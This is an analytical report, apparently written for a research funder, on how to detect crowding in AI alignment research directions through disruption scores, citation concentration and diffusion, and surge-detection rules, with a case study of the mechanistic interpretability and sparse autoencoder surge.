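Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the fall to entries with no recorded references. If a database lists no references for a paper, the index can't count any later paper as citing them, so B and R are both zero. The index is then F ÷ F, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Such entries were more common among older papers. A bug in plotting software had also hidden the papers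 and patents with a score of 1 from the original charts. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain some. When they removed all the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that many of these errors came from the free database their critics had used. The Web of Science, the original study's main source, contained 48 of the 100 sampled papers and had recorded references correctly for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also found that about a fifth of their critics' matched sample was non-research material, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Using the critics' data and leaving out everything without references, they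 still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's new title says that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, a weaker claim than the 2024 title made. However, a statement from VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, says that almost the entire decline disappears.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) raised a separate problem in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Average disruption scores should fall over time partly because there is more work to cite, as The Economist explains in *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Petersen and colleagues' reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that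 a compromise might be emerging.

The reply makes a good case that some decline remains after the correction. But missing references could easily distort a funder's data on one direction, especially since a database may not count links in forum posts as references. Suppose 10% of a direction's entries have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest average 0.02. The overall average is 0.118. If better record-keeping cuts the share of entries with missing references to 2%, the average falls by two thirds, to about 0.04, with no change in the research. A funder should exclude entries without references and check a sample of them by hand.

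Even with clean data, the index would still depend on citing habits. Larrègue and Gingras reanalysed data from another study and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. This may be because researchers in some countries cite local work in place of the international papers that others cite.

Relabelled work may even score well on measures of disruption. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes research by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations and researchers ignoring work in other subfields. A researcher who renames an old idea without citing its source can make it look like a break with the past.

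### Testing automated scores against experts

A program that scores novelty can make mistakes as early as when it identifies a paper's concepts. Wang and Wu tested three programs against hand-made labels for 200 titles. Their measure penalises both missed and spurious concepts and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.66, while the two older tools scored 0.05 and 0.07. Newer models may do better, but a funder should repeat the test on its own papers. The test by Bao and colleagues showed that embeddings make mistakes too.

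A score can predict citations without measuring novelty. Wang and Wu also scored groups of papers by giving more weight to rare concepts and to concepts whose use was still mostly in the future. In groups of 125 papers, this score correlated at 0.77 with the logarithm of average citations. But papers that use a concept early gain citations as its use grows, so the score partly measures future popularity. The plain count of distinct concepts correlated negatively with citations at all three group sizes, though none of these correlations was statistically significant.

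Peer-review scores are not a reliable standard either. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model reviewers who check a paper's claims with probability q and otherwise rely on a noisy impression. The correlation between their scores and the papers' true value is:

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance in true value between papers. If reviewers check half the papers and r is 1, the correlation is 0.89. As a topic matures and papers become more alike in value, r rises, and when r reaches 4 the correlation is 0.71. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that review scores may become less informative as a direction becomes crowded.

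A better test is to show experts pairs of papers without any scores, ask which paper adds more to earlier work, and count how often the program picks the same one. Random guessing would match the experts on half the pairs. If the program matches them on 60 of 100 pairs, its true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, so it may be no better than guessing. The funder also needs to know how often the experts agree with each other. If they agree on only 75% of pairs, 60% is a better result than it would be if they always agreed.

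Milojević used equal-sized samples from physics, astronomy and biomedicine, and Wang and Wu used language-processing papers. Neither study compared its counts with experts' judgments of novelty or examined alignment research separately. A funder would need to validate these measures on alignment papers before using them to inform its decisions.

### A blind reading

The cheapest check is to have experts read a sample of papers from each period without knowing which period each came from. The funder draws 60 papers at random from before the program and 60 from after it, and pairs each earlier paper with a later one. It removes dates, authors and venues, and replaces the names of AI models with neutral labels, since a paper about GPT-2 is probably older than one about GPT-4. With each paper, readers get short summaries of the five most similar earlier papers. They decide which paper in each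 pair added more to what researchers already knew.

Three readers judge every pair, and the majority decides. If the two periods are equally good, each should win about 30 of the 60 pairs. The earlier period would have to win at least 39 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. At 20 minutes a pair, the three readers would need 60 hours in total. Paying them £100 an hour would cost £6,000, less than an eighth of the smallest typical grant from the Alignment Project.

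At least one reader should come from a neighbouring direction, because people who work in the direction under review have a stake in the answer. Readers should also guess which paper in each pair is older. If they are usually right, the blinding has failed, and their verdicts may reflect prior beliefs about whether the direction is declining.

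## Measuring citation concentration and how far citations spread

A funder can look for crowding in a direction's citations once other researchers have had time to respond to its papers. It can measure concentration, which is how unequally citations fall on the papers, and diffusion, which is how distant the citing papers are, in subject and social ties, from the papers they cite. Low diffusion has the better record as a warning sign, since biomedical subfields with low diffusion were more likely to lose citations suddenly. Nobody appears to have tested either measure as a warning sign in alignment research.

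### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for income inequality. It is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all. To calculate it, a funder ranks n papers from least to most cited and writes c(i) for the citations of the paper at rank i:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) × c(i) ÷ (n × total citations)

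If ten papers have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 citations, the Gini coefficient is 0.73. Leaving out the two uncited papers lowers it to 0.66, so a funder comparing years needs to treat uncited papers the same way in each.

Citation counts for recent papers can look very unequal by chance. If papers received citations at random, averaging one each, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.52, because many papers would have none and a few would have three or four. With an average of ten each, it would be about 0.18. A funder should therefore compare papers of the same age and check their Gini coefficient against the one expected if the same number of citations were allocated at random.

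The share of citations that goes to the top 1% of papers is easier to explain but less stable when a direction has few papers. With 400 papers, the top 1% is only four, so one popular survey article could change the figure a lot. The share going to the top 10% would be more reliable.

### Why new papers struggle in large fields

The main evidence that growth concentrates citations comes from Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They analysed about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, and 1.8 billion citations. For each subject and year, they counted the citations that new papers gave to other papers in the subject, then compared years with few new papers to years with many. In the largest subjects, the Gini coefficient for citations was around 0.5.

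| Papers published a year | Citations to top 0.1% | Citations to top 1% | Citations to bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Leading papers were also harder to displace in large fields. Chu and Evans compared each year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers with the next year's. The correlation was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000, where 1 would mean the order never changed. In the largest fields, the most cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year, and those further down received about a quarter fewer.

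A new paper in a large field was less likely to reach the top 0.1%. The few that did took a median of less than a year, compared with nine years in a field with 1,000 papers. Papers in large fields almost never reached the top gradually, through readers finding them in other papers' references.

The first of Chu and Evans's two explanations is overload. Readers and reviewers with too many papers to judge make sense of each one by relating it to work they already know. Authors respond by tying their papers to famous ones, which then collect even more citations. An idea that doesn't fit a familiar category is less likely to be published or read.

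The second explanation is competition between new ideas. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, a single grain can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far. A good idea may similarly need a period of undivided attention that it can't get in a crowded field.

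Fields also get older as they grow, so age could explain some of these patterns. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans try to separate the effects of size and age. Within a subject, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, growing from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18, far less than the raw difference of 0.49. Much of that difference probably comes from age or from lasting differences between subjects.

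### What concentration can mean for a direction

Alignment directions are much smaller than the fields in which these effects were strongest. A researcher could at least skim the abstracts of the roughly 417 interpretability papers that Silva counted for 2025. Overload is more likely in machine learning as a whole, where alignment researchers also read and publish. Chu and Evans could not study smaller specialties, and they acknowledge that progress may now happen in them.

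High concentration can also be harmless. The most cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has held that position every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans doubt that anyone would call the field stagnant. The article describes a way to measure protein, which many laboratories need to do. A benchmark or software library that every interpretability team used would also concentrate citations, and it might be the best thing the direction had produced.

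Any rise should also be compared with the trend in the surrounding field. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers. After researchers introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, the Gini coefficient for each year's citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly. An alignment direction with the same rise would only have matched the trend in computer science.

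A Gini coefficient means little unless the reader knows which papers it covers. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found an average of 0.81 across the articles of individual leading scientists, well above the figure for whole subjects. A funder can use the yearly coefficients that Chu and Evans published for each subject as a historical baseline, if it counts citations the way they did.

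### How the diffusion index works

Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, tested whether a subfield is more likely to lose attention suddenly if its citations come mostly from people and topics close to it. They worked in five steps:

1. Place papers in two spaces. A program learned one list of 100 numbers for each paper from its medical subject headings, which gives its position in "scientific space". It learned another list from the paper's authors, which gives its position in "social space". Papers lie close together in social space when their authors have worked together or share collaborators.
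2. Define the subfields. Kang and colleagues started from 28,504 papers by elite biomedical scientists and used the PubMed database's similar-article function to find the papers most closely related to each. This produced 28,504 subfields with nearly 1.9 million papers between them.
3. Measure the distances. For each subfield and year, they took every paper from that year or the year before that cited the subfield. They then averaged the distance (1 − cosine similarity) between the citing and cited papers, separately in each space.
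4. Identify collapses. They compared each year's citations with those of two years earlier and scaled the change by how much that subfield's citations usually varied. A subfield collapsed if the change was among the lowest 0.5% of all such changes and its citations went on falling, on average, in later years.
5. Relate collapse to diffusion one year earlier. The model allowed for the subfield's age, size, growth, citations and retractions, among other things.

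By this rule, 4,480 subfields (15.7%) had collapsed by the end of 2019. That share is far more than 0.5% because the threshold applies to yearly changes, and each subfield has dozens of them.

The model's coefficient for social diffusion was −0.277 per standard deviation. Moving from one standard deviation above the average to one below therefore multiplies the odds of collapse by e^(2 × 0.277), or 1.74, an increase of 74% (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). The same calculation for scientific diffusion gives an increase of about 50%.

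Subfields rarely collapse in any one year. There were 4,480 collapses in about 1.3 million yearly observations, an average risk of about 0.3% a year. A 74% increase around that average would raise a subfield's annual risk from roughly 0.26% to 0.45%. But the risks add up over time. Of the subfields in the lowest tenth for social diffusion, 22.5% had collapsed by age 20, compared with 9.1% in the highest tenth.

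Kang and colleagues think social diffusion matters more than diffusion across subjects because outsiders are less likely to reproduce a close-knit group's findings, as with the drug claims that Wu and colleagues describe. Staying within one subject is less worrying, since a breast cancer treatment can be just as good if it is irrelevant to heart disease. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) likewise describes how scientists trust each other's results more as they grow closer, while genuine replication becomes less likely.

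The model also included concentration, which was not a useful warning. Inequality in a subfield's lifetime citations had no clear relationship with collapse, and collapse was less likely when recent citations were more unequal, other things being equal. This is a good reason for a funder who can track only one of the two measures to choose diffusion.

### Heart stem cells and cancer immunotherapy

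Kang and colleagues illustrate the index with two famous papers. In 2002, Piero Anversa's group reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might regenerate its muscle. The paper had 887 citations by the end of 2019, 55% of them in the first five years. Anversa also sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on panels that reviewed NIH grants. Outside researchers could not reproduce key results from the group. In 2018, Harvard Medical School and the hospital where Anversa had worked called for the retraction of more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data.

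The other paper, published in 2000 by a team that included Tasuku Honjo, was about a mechanism that restrains the immune response. Some later cancer treatments block this mechanism. Only 12% of the paper's 2,469 citations came in the first five years. Honjo shared a Nobel Prize in 2018 for work in this area.

The distance between the immunotherapy paper and the papers citing it grew over time, with correlations of 0.48 in scientific space and 0.47 in social space. For the heart paper, both correlations were close to zero, so later citations came from no further away than early ones.

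Kang and colleagues chose the papers knowing how each turned out, and the correlations draw on 17 or more years of citations, so the comparison doesn't show that a funder could have told the papers apart after five years. The heart research is also an unusual case because it involved fraud. The larger analysis is better evidence, partly because low diffusion was still linked to collapse after accounting for retractions.

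### What followed a collapse

Researchers who had published in a subfield within two years of its collapse went on to write fewer papers than those who had entered earlier, and the gap remained ten years later. Kang and colleagues suggest that the collapse may have hurt the late entrants' careers. Seniority could explain part of the gap, since earlier entrants had more time to build laboratories and find collaborators. Still, the possible harm to careers should worry a funder whose program recruits students into an already popular direction.

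Papers in more than 80% of collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after attention had collapsed, with a median of six grants per subfield by the end of 2019. New grants had peaked about seven years before the collapse and then declined. Kang and colleagues extrapolated the curve of that decline and found that new grants would have reached zero three years after the collapse, but actual funding fell more slowly.

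The comparison with the curve is weak evidence of waste, because any curve that bends downwards like this one eventually reaches zero. Some of the later grants may also have paid for better work on the same question. Kang and colleagues point out that the scandal over heart stem cells harmed researchers who were studying regeneration with more rigorous methods. A funder that cut off the whole subject would have harmed them further.

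The timing of the peak matters more to a funder. If grants peak seven years before a collapse, a warning one year ahead comes after most of the money has been spent. Kang and colleagues write that tracking diffusion can give several years' warning, but their main model used diffusion from only one year before.

### Applying the index to alignment

Citations to a direction may collapse because researchers have answered its question or found a better method, in which case the funding may have been well spent. A direction can also stay oversubscribed for years while its citations rise, because the surplus teams cite each other. Kang and colleagues found that research from collapsed subfields was less likely to lead to clinical applications, which is some evidence that collapse is related to value. But nobody has shown that low diffusion predicts that the next project will have low value, which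 is what a funder needs to know.

The data would also be worse for alignment than for biomedicine. Biomedical papers carry headings from a standard list, but alignment papers don't, so a funder would have to build its scientific space from the papers' text. A database may also leave out forum posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers discuss their work. Most people who post there probably belong to the community already, so leaving out their posts could make a direction look less insular than it is.

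A young direction is usually close-knit because few people work on it yet. Kang and colleagues note that small, dense networks may be essential for starting risky projects, and they compared each subfield only with others of the same age. In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) found that how densely a field's terms connect is related to the field's age and short-term survival. Alignment has few directions of any given age, so a funder would struggle to say what level of diffusion is normal at that age.

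The program can also lower diffusion. A fellowship that places newcomers with a few established mentors creates ties between newcomers and mentors, and the newcomers will naturally cite their mentors' papers. Even if all ten of Neel Nanda's MATS scholars had come from distant fields, their joint papers would have placed them close to him in social space.

*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, a post summarising the study, describes work outside biomedicine as a natural next step. A replication by an unconnected team would be especially useful, because James Evans co-wrote this study and the studies by Chu and by Lu and colleagues. Most of the evidence on both citation measures therefore comes from one circle of researchers, which is the situation Kang and colleagues warn about.

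### How insular AI safety research is

The best-known figure on insularity in AI safety comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and linked authors who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two authors in the same field, a measure they call "homophily". If authors had chosen collaborators regardless of field, the figure would have been about 50%.

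Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data are good evidence that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, but they don't show whom those researchers cite. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they considered citations a noisier sign of engagement, and they say that their results do not rule out an exchange of ideas.

The figure also can't show whether any one direction within safety is insular. A paper by an interpretability researcher and an evaluations specialist counts as a link within safety, however different their work. Coauthoring with a neuroscientist who has not published on AI safety or ethics before adds no link, because the network includes only authors with at least two papers in the collection.

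Other results in the same study make the divide look smaller. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 15.0% of pairs of two ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller also classed 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. The published percentages are consistent with a calculation that included only safety and ethics researchers, so the 83.1% figure may exclude the mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the two communities.

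Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring citations. They had a language model read 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and record whether each one referred to the other field. About 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never did, and the rest usually did so only in passing.

Separation like this is common in other fields. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) examines biologists who use the same kind of computer simulation. After adjusting for subfield size, 86% of citations in ecology and 84% in epidemiology stayed within the subfield. Citations and co-authorship aren't directly comparable, but figures above 80% are clearly not unique to AI safety.

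Interpretability research has been widely read in at least one field, language processing. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (*From Insights to Actions*, 2024) built a network of 185,384 papers around two leading language processing conferences from 2018 to 2023. Most citations to papers on interpretability and analysis came from outside that topic. But the category was much broader than mechanistic interpretability, and other topics got a similar share of their citations from outside. Mosbach and colleagues also found that the most influential papers on other topics cited interpretability findings without relying on them, so a citation from another topic may be only a courtesy.

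### Simpler measures for a small direction

A funder without the data to build two spaces can start by measuring the share of a direction's citations that comes from the direction's own papers. The funder has to correct this share for size, because as a direction grows, its own papers make up more of the papers that could cite it.

| | Before the program | After |
|---|---|---|
| New safety papers in the year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
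| Of these, papers in the direction | 100 | 400 |
| Citations of the direction from its own papers | 300 | 1,400 |
| Citations of it from other safety papers | 200 | 600 |
| Inside share of citations | 60% | 70% |
| Citations per inside paper | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Citations per outside paper | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Inside rate divided by outside rate | 13.5 | 9.3 |

*Invented figures.*

This direction has become more useful to neighbouring research areas, although the rise in its inside share from 60% to 70% makes it look more insular. The average outside paper now cites it 69% more often, and the gap in citation rates between inside and outside papers has narrowed.

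The funder can approximate social diffusion by counting the citing papers whose authors have never written a paper with any of the cited paper's authors. In alignment, it should also treat people as connected if they share a mentor, an employer or a fellowship cohort, since these ties often exist without a joint paper.

Independent tests of a direction's claims would be more informative than citations of either kind. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that none of ten sampled alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, and a new paper can hardly cite a replication of a claim it has just made. A funder could instead take a direction's ten best-known claims, wait two years, and count the independent teams that have tested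 each one.

### How long citations take

Citations accumulate too slowly to give an early judgment of a new program. If a funder follows the Alignment Project's timetable, allows six months to two years for papers, and then counts citations over two years, it gets its first complete measurement roughly three to four and a half years after launch. A shorter citation window would give results sooner, but many papers would have only one or two citations, so the measurement would mostly reflect chance.

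Most directions have older papers that are already collecting citations, so the funder can calculate diffusion for those papers before the program launches and update the figure every year. This shows whether outsiders are using the direction's earlier work, but not whether they will use the work the program has paid for.

Reference lists are available as soon as new papers appear. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) measures the percentage of a subfield's references that go to work in the same subfield. This percentage was much higher for machine translation than for another language-processing subfield of similar size, so it doesn't depend on size alone. A high percentage shows that researchers draw mostly on each other's work, not that outsiders ignore it. However, a funder can calculate it about two years sooner than diffusion.

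## How soon the indicators would have flagged past surges

Paper counts can give some early warning that a topic is about to grow, but nobody appears to have shown that they can warn of oversubscription. In a test on 223 AI topics, about a quarter of the alarms correctly predicted growth. The rule used in that test could have flagged mechanistic interpretability anywhere from 15 months before Google DeepMind's team stepped back from sparse autoencoders to nine months afterward, depending mainly on how many papers appeared in 2022.

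### The rules of a fair test

Researchers can back-test an indicator by applying it to old data as if the later years had not happened yet. It is easy to do this badly, because everyone already knows which topics took off. A fair back-test follows four rules:

- Use only what was available on each date. A count for 2023 isn't complete until the year's last conference has accepted its papers. Topic labels matter too, since a list drawn up in 2026 will include "large language models" because everyone now knows they were important.
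- Fix the thresholds before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise it is always possible to find a threshold that fits the past.
- Include topics that did not surge. A test that leaves them out can't produce a false alarm.
- Name the event and a deadline for it. "The direction became crowded" is too vague to score, but "the yearly number of papers tripled within three years" is not.

*How Are Topics Born?* (Salatino, Osborne and Motta, 2017) has a good comparison group but still breaks some of these rules. It compared 75 computer science topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2010 with 100 topics established before 2000. In the five years before a new topic appeared, the research areas related to it were becoming connected significantly faster than those around the established topics. This is useful evidence that new topics leave traces before they have a name. But the study found those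 areas by starting from topics already known to have emerged, which a funder could not have done at the time.

The study also can't show how often such a trace would be a false alarm, because new topics made up 43% of its sample and are much rarer in practice. Suppose the trace appears before 80% of new topics and around 20% of established ones. In a sample like this one, 75% of the traces would precede a new topic. If only 5% of the areas a funder watches are about to produce a new topic, that share would fall to 17%.

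### A test on 223 AI topics

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested a warning rule on a much more relevant set of topics. They extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, and merged variants of the same term. They found that many topics stayed small for years and then grew very quickly. For example, papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023 and 2,101 in 2025.

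Their rule flags a topic that meets four criteria:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one or both of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

Khanbayov and Kurban applied the rule to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. They counted a topic as having surged if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as it had in 2022.

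| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 topics the rule flagged, 19 surged, a precision of 27%. The rule flagged 19 of the 30 topics that surged, a recall of 63%. The base rate was 13.5% (30 of all 223 topics surged), so a flagged topic was twice as likely to surge as a topic picked at random. Among the topics without a flag, 7% surged.

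The percentage of correct answers is misleading here. The rule was right about 160 topics (72%), but a rule that never raised an alarm would have been right about 193 (87%) without flagging any surges.

The figures are also imprecise because there were so few surges. If the topics were independent, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%, and the true recall from 46% to 78%. The actual ranges are wider because related topics tend to surge together. The study even lists "diffusion model" and "diffusion models" separately in its ranking of popular topics, so it may have counted one surge as two hits.

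Interpretability was one of the 11 misses. Its yearly count grew 4.4-fold, but it failed the first criterion because it had already appeared in the data before 2020. Generative models grew 4.8-fold and failed for the same reason. A rule that requires a topic to be new can't detect an old topic that surges again, and many alignment directions have long histories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders back to research from the 1990s. "Mechanistic interpretability" was a new enough label to meet the criterion, so whether the rule could catch this surge depended on which label the funder used.

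### How fair the test was

Khanbayov and Kurban did well on two of the four rules by including topics that didn't surge and defining a surge precisely. They also set the thresholds using only data from 2017 to 2021, but they chose the four criteria with hindsight, basing them on five famous surges. These included large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from images. In their data, language models surged in 2023 and Gaussian splatting first appeared in 2024. Both dates fall in the test period, so the criteria may do worse on future surges.

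The definition of a surge doesn't fully allow for the growth of the field, although Khanbayov and Kurban write that it avoids this problem. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, or 2.3 times as many. A topic that kept the same share of papers would therefore have grown 2.3 times, and it needed only a 32% increase in share to reach the threefold rise that counts as a surge.

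A cleaner test has begun. The rule flagged 126 topics in the 2025 data, and Khanbayov and Kurban published their leading candidates for 2026 to 2028. If the 27% precision holds, about 34 of the 126 will triple. The list includes mechanistic interpretability, which they think could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

### Growth is the wrong event

The 27% is not the chance that a flagged direction will become oversubscribed. If half of the topics that surged had become oversubscribed and none of the others had, only about 13% of the rule's alarms would have been followed by oversubscription.

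The scoring may even count correct warnings of oversubscription as false alarms. Many of the 52 false alarms were topics that grew fast up to 2022 and then levelled off. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar examples from different ones, peaked at 2.1 times its 2022 count, so it probably grew more slowly than the field. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error, peaked at 1.6 times its 2022 count. A topic that attracts many researchers and then stalls may well have been oversubscribed, but it may also have stalled because researchers had answered the main questions or moved the same work to a new label.

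The rule looks for sudden jumps, so it would also miss a direction that became oversubscribed gradually. Papers on reinforcement learning rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025 without a sudden jump, and their share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. The rule would not have flagged the topic even if its useful questions had been running out.

A surge can end for reasons unrelated to its size. Neural radiance fields, a method for building three-dimensional scenes, peaked at 31 papers at one computer vision conference in 2023. Gaussian splatting then appeared and reached about 38 papers there in 2025, while the older method declined. The best unfunded project now used a different method, so further work on the old one was a worse use of money. The older method's paper count could not have predicted this change.

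To test a rule against oversubscription itself, someone would have to judge, for many directions, whether the next project was worth less than the best alternative. Alignment may have too few directions for this. If oversubscription were as common among the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call as surges were among the 223 topics, about three areas would be oversubscribed. With three cases, a rule's measured recall could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

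### The interpretability surge, date by date

The surge in mechanistic interpretability is the best documented in alignment research, because a program and a leading team both announced that they were changing course. Khanbayov and Kurban also counted the field's papers from 2023 to 2025. The table combines these records and shows which counts were available at the time.

| Date | Event | Conference papers on mechanistic interpretability |
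|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Two groups use sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models | 13 of 12,121 (0.11%) |
| Spring 2024 | MATS plans to reduce mechanistic interpretability's share of its next program | Latest full year: 13 |
| Mid-2024 | Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters | Latest full year: 13 |
| End of 2024 | The year's last conference takes place | 27 of 14,399 (0.19%), 2.1 times the year before |
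| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's team gives sparse autoencoder research a lower priority | Latest full year: 27 |
| End of 2025 | The same team describes its turn to "pragmatic" interpretability | 100 of 19,800 (0.51%), 3.7 times the year before |

Lamsiyah and colleagues credit the two 2023 papers, from groups led by Cunningham and Bricken, with establishing the method for language models. Within about a year, the method had become a central part of the field.

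### Why Google DeepMind stepped back

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained the decision in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders but had no list of a model's true features to compare the results with, so they didn't know how well the method worked. They reasoned that if it was ever going to help with a hard problem, such as detecting deception, it should already do something that simpler tools could not.

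The team trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. The simpler classifier was a linear probe, trained directly on the model's activations. It scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

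Classifiers that used only a few sparse autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected them to do better because they would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team check the data. Through one feature that seemed to respond to question marks, the team noticed that only the harmless examples included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team then removed accidental differences like this from the prompts, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may understate how useful sparse autoencoders were.

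Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had reported similar disappointments when they used sparse autoencoders to classify text, make models forget information or steer their behaviour. Most of the clear successes were in narrow or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in the method. They had not committed to abandoning it, and said that future work should concentrate on its basic limitations instead of small gains in reconstructing activations.

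By the end of 2025, the team had changed how it chose projects more generally. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described starting from a concrete safety goal, choosing a proxy task on today's models, and using that task to check whether the research is helping. The team aims to check exploratory work after about two weeks. Nanda said that the team had learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was mainly improving scores on measures it considered mediocre, and much more once it tried to use sparse autoencoders. They were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind.

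### When the paper counts would have raised an alarm

Khanbayov and Kurban's rule requires 2.5-fold growth in one of the last two years. Growth was 2.1-fold in 2024 and 3.7-fold in 2025, so going by those two years alone, the rule would have flagged the surge at the end of 2025, nine months after the team stepped back.

But the rise in 2023 may also have been large enough. There were 13 papers that year, so the rule would have registered fast growth only if there had been five or fewer in 2022. The paper doesn't report the 2022 figure, though the topic counts that Khanbayov and Kurban released should contain it. The rule also required the topic to appear at three conferences, which it did in 2025, but the paper doesn't give the number for earlier years.

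| Papers in 2022 | First year at three or more conferences | Alarm | Compared with March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2023 or earlier | End of 2023 | 15 months before |
| 5 or fewer | 2024 | End of 2024 | 3 months before |
| 6 or more | Any year up to 2025 | End of 2025 | 9 months after |
| Any number | 2025 | End of 2025 | 9 months after |

*Worked out from the rule and the published counts.*

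There were probably five or fewer conference papers in 2022. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. If conference papers also tripled in 2023, there would have been about four in 2022. This estimate is rough because the two sources grew at different rates in 2024, 2.6-fold in the database and 2.1-fold at the conferences. One more publication in 2022 would also have reduced the database's growth in 2023 from threefold to 2.25-fold.

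The threshold is unreliable when paper counts are small. If papers appear independently, a rise from 13 to 27 is compatible with underlying growth by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 4. The rule gives different results for growth by factors of 2.1 and 2.5, but with so few papers that difference could easily be chance.

Some of the growth may also have come from researchers relabeling work they already did. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that many researchers do related work without using the term, and that probing, an older technique from language processing, is now classed as mechanistic. If researchers were relabeling existing work, the jump from 27 papers to 100 overstates how many new projects had started.

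Even the earliest alarm would have been hard to act on. The rule flagged almost a third of all topics in the 2022 test, so a funder at the end of 2023 would probably have seen mechanistic interpretability listed among dozens of topics. The alarm would have correctly predicted growth, since the number of papers rose almost eightfold over the next two years, but it would not have shown whether sparse autoencoders worked.

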